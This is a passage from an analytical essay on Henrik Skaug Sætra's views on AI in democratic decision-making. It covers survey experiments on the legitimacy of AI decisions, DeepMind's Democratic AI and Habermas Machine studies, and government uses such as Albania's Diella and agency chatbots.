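AI alone scored lowest on input, process and outcome. Compared with politicians alone, it scored about half a point lower on input and about a third of a point lower on both process and acceptance. On achieving the goals, it scored 3.15, against 3.37 for politicians and 3.29 for the hybrid, though the difference from the hybrid was not statistically significant. The hybrid matched politicians on process and outcome but scored about a quarter of a point lower on input. These results went against the hypotheses of Starke and Lünich, who had expected AI to do well on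 outcomes. Input ratings were very poor even for politicians alone, who scored only 1.90 out of 5.

A volunteer panel does not represent the German public, and nearly 60 percent of the participants had higher education. In the summer of 2022, Lünich, Roth and Starke ran a follow-up with 1,205 Germans, using quotas for age, gender and education (*With AI through the energy crisis?*, 2026). The decision was where to build wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a public authority gave final approval in both versions. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input, with no significant difference on process or outcome. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security did not change these results.

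The pattern is the same as in 2019, but the comparison is less favorable to the AI. Participants compared it with citizens' councils, which are unusually participatory and not a routine part of German planning. The gap in input might be smaller if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning office. The AI in the text did use data on local acceptance, but participants apparently did not regard this as equal to having a say.

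Other surveys also find that people prefer AI in a helping role. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by algorithm*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. Respondents were more supportive of AI that helps members decide than of AI that decides for them, which people in the UK resisted especially strongly. Researchers at Åbo Akademi University (2025) surveyed 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens about child protection. Both groups saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human kept discretion, and the effects were larger among the administrators.

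In the survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), however, people trusted government more but felt less in control when they read about the benefits of AI in routine tasks. When the text emphasized the risks of delegating to AI, trust fell below its level for human officials.

These ratings cannot show whether an arrangement is rightful. Starke and Lünich's participants all saw the same budget but judged it differently depending on who had supposedly made it. Ratings also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports research on public-sector hiring in which people who had first considered the limits of human judgement viewed AI more favourably. A government could therefore raise its ratings by reminding people of those limits,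 without giving anyone more power. People can also distrust a system that treats them fairly.

Averages can also hide the views of the people with most at stake. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK about using AI to make benefit decisions faster but less accurately. The general public tolerated a modest loss of accuracy, while claimants were less willing to accept AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who did not receive benefits were especially likely to misjudge claimants' views, even with an incentive to judge them correctly. Telling participants they could appeal to a human administrator made little difference to their view of the system. Majority approval is a poor argument for a system's right to decide if the majority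 approves because the errors affect other people.

### Two assumptions and a public debate

Sætra concludes that the case for AI in politics depends on two controversial assumptions. One is that some political questions are purely technical, so a machine can optimise the answer without any political judgement. He objects that every political decision distributes benefits and harms. Even a traffic system that minimises total delay makes some drivers wait so that others can move, and a city might prefer to prioritise buses or ambulances. The objection also applies to his own suggestion that AI might plan roads across several districts, unless people first decide how to weigh one district's losses against another's gains.

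The other assumption is that a society loses nothing of value when people stop deciding. Sætra accepts that people may make worse decisions than a machine. But he follows Alexis de Tocqueville in thinking that they learn about the issues and about one another by taking part. A comparison of policy results would not measure this benefit.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont gives a related reason to value participation. She argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. Shortcuts that require blind deference, for instance to experts, prevent this. Critics of government by algorithm extend her argument to what they call the algocratic shortcut, in which citizens must defer to software that gives them no reasons they could examine or dispute. They add that automation gives citizens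 fewer chances to take part, even in small matters. If sensors report every broken street light, residents have one less reason to contact the council and find out who runs it.

That example extends the argument beyond Sætra's list of harms, where the threat to self-rule appears mainly under the "supplant" type. It also shows a weakness in the argument, since few people would leave street lights broken for the sake of civic education. Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that a practice should be judged by how much blind deference it requires. By that standard, a sensor that reports a fault is much less troubling than software that sets a family's benefit with no way to explain the amount.

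Sætra's remedy is public debate before adoption. He argues that a democratic society should first decide on its fundamental goals and values, and only then ask whether AI would help to reach them. He also points to "society-in-the-loop", a proposal by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, who later co-wrote the study of benefit claimants. Whereas a human in the loop checks a system's decisions one by one, society in the loop means that the public decides which values the system should serve and how to trade them off, and monitors whether the system does so.

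Debating a system before adopting it faces Collingridge's dilemma, because that is when people know least about its effects. Sætra also says that governments already use AI in many areas. Society would have to reconsider each system after it had been running for a while, and could act on its conclusion only if it had kept the backup that Sætra asked for in 2020.

Sætra calls for broad and real involvement but does not say how much would be enough. A ministry that put a questionnaire online for three weeks and one that paid a random sample of citizens to deliberate for a year could both say they had followed his advice. He also does not say whether benefit claimants should have more weight than other citizens in a debate about benefit software, although Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this could decide the outcome.

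## Sætra's later views and government use of AI, 2022 to 2026

After 2021, Sætra wrote less about how much of a decision a machine takes over and more about what a democracy loses when machines take part. Two of his main examples are systems from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. One designs rules for sharing money, and the other writes statements that a divided group can agree on.

### Democratic AI

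Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked whether an AI could design a way of sharing wealth that most people would vote for. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. The head player always gets ten coins, and the other three get between two and ten each. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent before a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute.

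Koster and colleagues began with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times whatever each player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the share of their coins that players gave, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich one who gives half. Suppose the head player gives four of ten coins, and each of the others has two coins and gives both. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16, and the rules divide it like this:

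| Rule | Paid to the head player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.9 | 4.7 |

To search for a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the human players. Another AI then tested rules on these artificial players and learned which ones won their votes. Finally, new human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid round.

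The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when the players started most unequal. It resembled that rule but paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. It also won 62.4 percent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

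In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) objected to calling the system "democratic". They regard it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and they think democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for the power to govern, and Robert Dahl thought it depended on many organised groups making themselves heard. In the deliberative democracy associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, citizens exchange arguments and may change their preferences as they do so. Sætra and his co-authors argue that an algorithm that adds up preferences excludes this deliberation. They also fear that describing AI loosely as "democratic" makes it easier to introduce technocracy.

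Koster and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense and wrote that their results did not support "AI government". They offered a research method and left it to elected representatives to put policies into effect. The objection therefore applies more to the label than to the experiment. It does apply to the game in one respect, because players could vote for a rule without giving anyone a reason.

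### The Habermas Machine

In July 2024, Sætra wrote in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an essay for the political science blog The Loop, that AI should facilitate deliberation, not replace it. He thought AI could expose people to one another's ideas or help them find effective climate policies, but he also valued the puzzlement and curiosity that arise when citizens meet.

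Three months later, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented a system in which citizens do not meet at all. They called it the Habermas Machine. It works in small groups of up to five people, and one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
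2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, and the system counts these predictions as if they were votes in an election.
4. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the participants choose between the first winner and the best revision.

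The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was moderate, at just over 56 percent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared opinions. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

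Sætra replied in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for Communications of the ACM. He called Tessler and colleagues' results statistically sound but denied that the procedure was deliberation. He asked readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. In his view, they would miss the friction through which people discover what others care about. He also criticised the study for measuring agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He feared that participants might examine the AI's statements less critically because they saw it as neutral, which would make it a "consensus machine".

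Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede much of this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when participants never interact, and say nobody yet knows whether a good and lasting agreement requires them. But they also note that some people write more honestly when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. This partly answers Sætra's question about understanding, but the evidence is self-reported and does not show that participants respected their opponents more.

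Tessler and colleagues' best argument concerns the people left out of a citizens' assembly. An assembly may do its members a lot of good, but a policy can affect millions who did not take part. Tessler and colleagues describe how 1,000 residents could participate. The machine would first find common ground within 100 tables of ten, then among ten clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each level. No human mediator could combine a thousand opinions at once, so Sætra's comparison with a face-to-face meeting may be wrong for a large population.

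But the experiment tested only small groups. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for large groups might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check them. Turnout could also fall. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, a system that scales to a thousand people is somewhat less appealing.

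An online platform at Stanford comes closer to what Sætra wants. An automated moderator ran the discussion, but participants talked to each other by video. In a 2023 study cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with a human moderator.

### The 2025 book and interview

Sætra published *Hvordan redde demokratiet fra kunstig intelligens* (*How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*) in Norwegian in March 2025. Written for general readers, the book is about how AI changes people's view of the world, their dealings with one another and the democratic process. The reviewer in the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv found it important and interesting but uneven.

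Sætra explained its main ideas in English on the podcast Pondering AI, in the episode *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He worries that people who let AI read, summarise and write for them will lose skills that citizens need: following an argument longer than a list of bullet points, working out what matters in it, and putting their own case in a way a particular listener might accept. Local politics is frustrating, but it gives people practice in these skills.

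He offered no measurements of such a decline in the interview, and the same technology could have the opposite effect. The outcome probably depends largely on whether the software asks people questions or writes for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI coach could ask people questions until they can state their own views clearly, which might help those who are less at ease with words. This is close to the "augment" type in Sætra's chapter.

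Sætra also warns that government chatbots teach people to see themselves as customers, who judge a service and demand what they are owed, rather than as citizens, who also have a duty to take part. He grants that chatbots are often useful, but he thinks people should be able to reach a human to whom the community has given a political task. The argument seems weak for routine matters. A Norwegian mother who gets her lump-sum grant in two minutes has hardly lost a chance to practise citizenship. The argument is stronger when an official has some discretion, because a citizen can then try to persuade the official.

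In the same interview, Sætra discussed both DeepMind systems again. He thought it a short step from the Habermas Machine to a digital twin, a model of a citizen that takes part in politics on that person's behalf. He admitted this has attractions, since people could instruct their twin and switch it off whenever they wanted to vote themselves. But somebody has to turn political questions into numbers the twins can process, and whoever does this gains power over the result.

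*Habermolt* (2026) takes this step. It argues that an AI mediator saves work for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, which would spare people the work that Sætra thinks makes them citizens.

### A change of mind or a change of question

In 2020 Sætra recommended an "agnostic stance" on the value of democracy. He accepted that people learn from politics, but thought that participatory projects like WeBuildAI could preserve this benefit. He saw little reason to accept worse policies if a system allowed both participation and efficiency. In the 2021 chapter he counted the loss of this learning as a disadvantage of taking people out of decisions, and suggested that messy procedures might suit a democratic society best. By 2025 he saw the messiness as the main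 point of these procedures, because people learn about each other and work out what they want through it.

Much of this change comes from Sætra asking a different question. In the 2020 article, he tested whether five objections would defeat an AI technocracy if AI really did govern better. He was still presenting that argument in June 2022 and at a University of Oslo seminar in 2023, where he added that if human involvement in politics matters, its supporters may need new and stronger defences of it. His later work is largely a search for better objections, which is consistent with finding the old ones weak. He still accepts that every democracy contains some technocracy and hopes that technology can help more people to take part.

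However, he seems to have changed his mind on two points. One is WeBuildAI, which in 2020 was his chief evidence that participation could survive under an AI technocracy. In the 2022 comment, he and his co-authors listed it as an example of superficial engagement with democratic theory, and wrote that participatory coding without a link to something like deliberation would be a "hollow form of democratization".

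The other point is more damaging to the 2020 argument, which requires people to settle their values and then leave policy to the machine. In the interview, Sætra said that a society's goals are "continually reestablished" through the democratic process. People may learn how much they value a local school only when the council proposes to close it. If so, a government that hands over policy also ends the debates that would have produced its future goals. Sætra's 2021 advice that a society should decide on its goals before considering AI has the same problem.

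### A mediator among the five types

Sætra's types describe what a machine does for a decision maker or in place of one. None of them quite covers the Habermas Machine, which mediates between people who are trying to reach a view together.

The Habermas Machine resembles support and assist but differs from both. It looks like support if a city council reads the final statement as advice, but support software analyses a problem, whereas the machine writes the citizens' own message to the council. Like assist software, it drafts a text that people must approve. In Sætra's example of assist, a caseworker can compare the draft with the applicant's file, but a participant using the Habermas Machine cannot easily tell whether a statement is fair to four people she has never spoken to. Augment applies to citizens, but it means teaching one person, which the machine does not do.

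The loop terms are also hard to apply here. Participants are in the loop at the end, when they choose the final statement. Before that, the system discards most of the candidate statements in an election based on predicted votes, without human involvement. Tessler and colleagues raise the risk that these predictions are less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If so, those people may never see the statement they would have preferred.

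### Announced and actual roles in government

Sætra's chapter has drawn little attention online. Straub and colleagues discuss it, but mainly to argue for their own scheme. The types are still useful for comparing what a government says about a system with what the system does.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over the awarding of public contracts. In Sætra's typology, that would be supplant, or at least alleviate if officials supervised it. Since January, Diella had been an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. That work barely involves the decisions that Sætra's types describe. The new title alone did not transfer any tender decisions to software. The presidential decree on the new government made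 Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still held the legal authority.

In the United States, the risk is that a system does more than its description suggests. The State Department's AI screening of foreign students, which Pamuk criticises, could belong to more than one of Sætra's types. If officials read the posts that the tool flags and decide for themselves, the type is "support" or "assist". If a match is enough to cancel a visa, the type is "alleviate". The reported pace of revocations, about 31 a day, does not show which type applies, because officials could have read that many files. The department gave no grounds, so the students could not tell which had happened.

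Legislaide, a tool for drafting bills, is an example of how little one can learn from the label "assist". At an event described by Harvard's Ash Center, its representative said that the tool does not replace human judgement and that the lawmaker's name will be on the bill. The representative also said that it cuts research and drafting from between three and six months to a few days. In Sætra's terms, the research is support and the drafting is assist. Because a bill has to get through a legislature, people usually have more chances to catch a mistake in it than in a benefit claim. But if the tool does save that much time, the sponsor may know far less about the subject than someone who had spent months on it, and her colleagues will rely on her to explain the bill.

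### One assistant, several types

In 2021 Sætra had in mind systems that each did one kind of task, such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, and the AI Economist. General-purpose language models now answer questions, analyse documents, write software and carry out long series of steps on instruction. According to Tessler and colleagues, the amount of text the largest models can consider at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

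An official in a benefits agency might use one such assistant for all of the following in a single day:

- She asks for a summary of research on child poverty before a meeting about the size of a grant (support).
- She has it draft a refusal letter, which she reads and signs (assist).
- She does not understand a rule about residence, so she asks it to explain the rule and test her on it (augment).
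- She tells it to approve simple address changes by itself and looks through the list on Friday (alleviate).

The agency has bought one product, so a register of its AI systems would probably contain one entry. The assistant's use would fall under Supplant with only another instruction and the necessary access, for instance if a manager let it set the conditions for a hardship payment and nobody reviewed the results. An employee can switch a general assistant from one type of use to another in the middle of a conversation. Agencies usually had to order new software to make such a change with older systems, which gave somebody a reason to ask whether they should.

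Even the mildest use gives the assistant some influence. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* points out that a chatbot's answer reflects choices about what to include or leave out and what to present as the consensus. Politicians and their advisers work to tight deadlines on many subjects at once, so they have good reason to accept a quick summary. If a summary of research on child poverty leaves out the studies that favour a larger grant, an official may go into a meeting without knowing there is a case for one.
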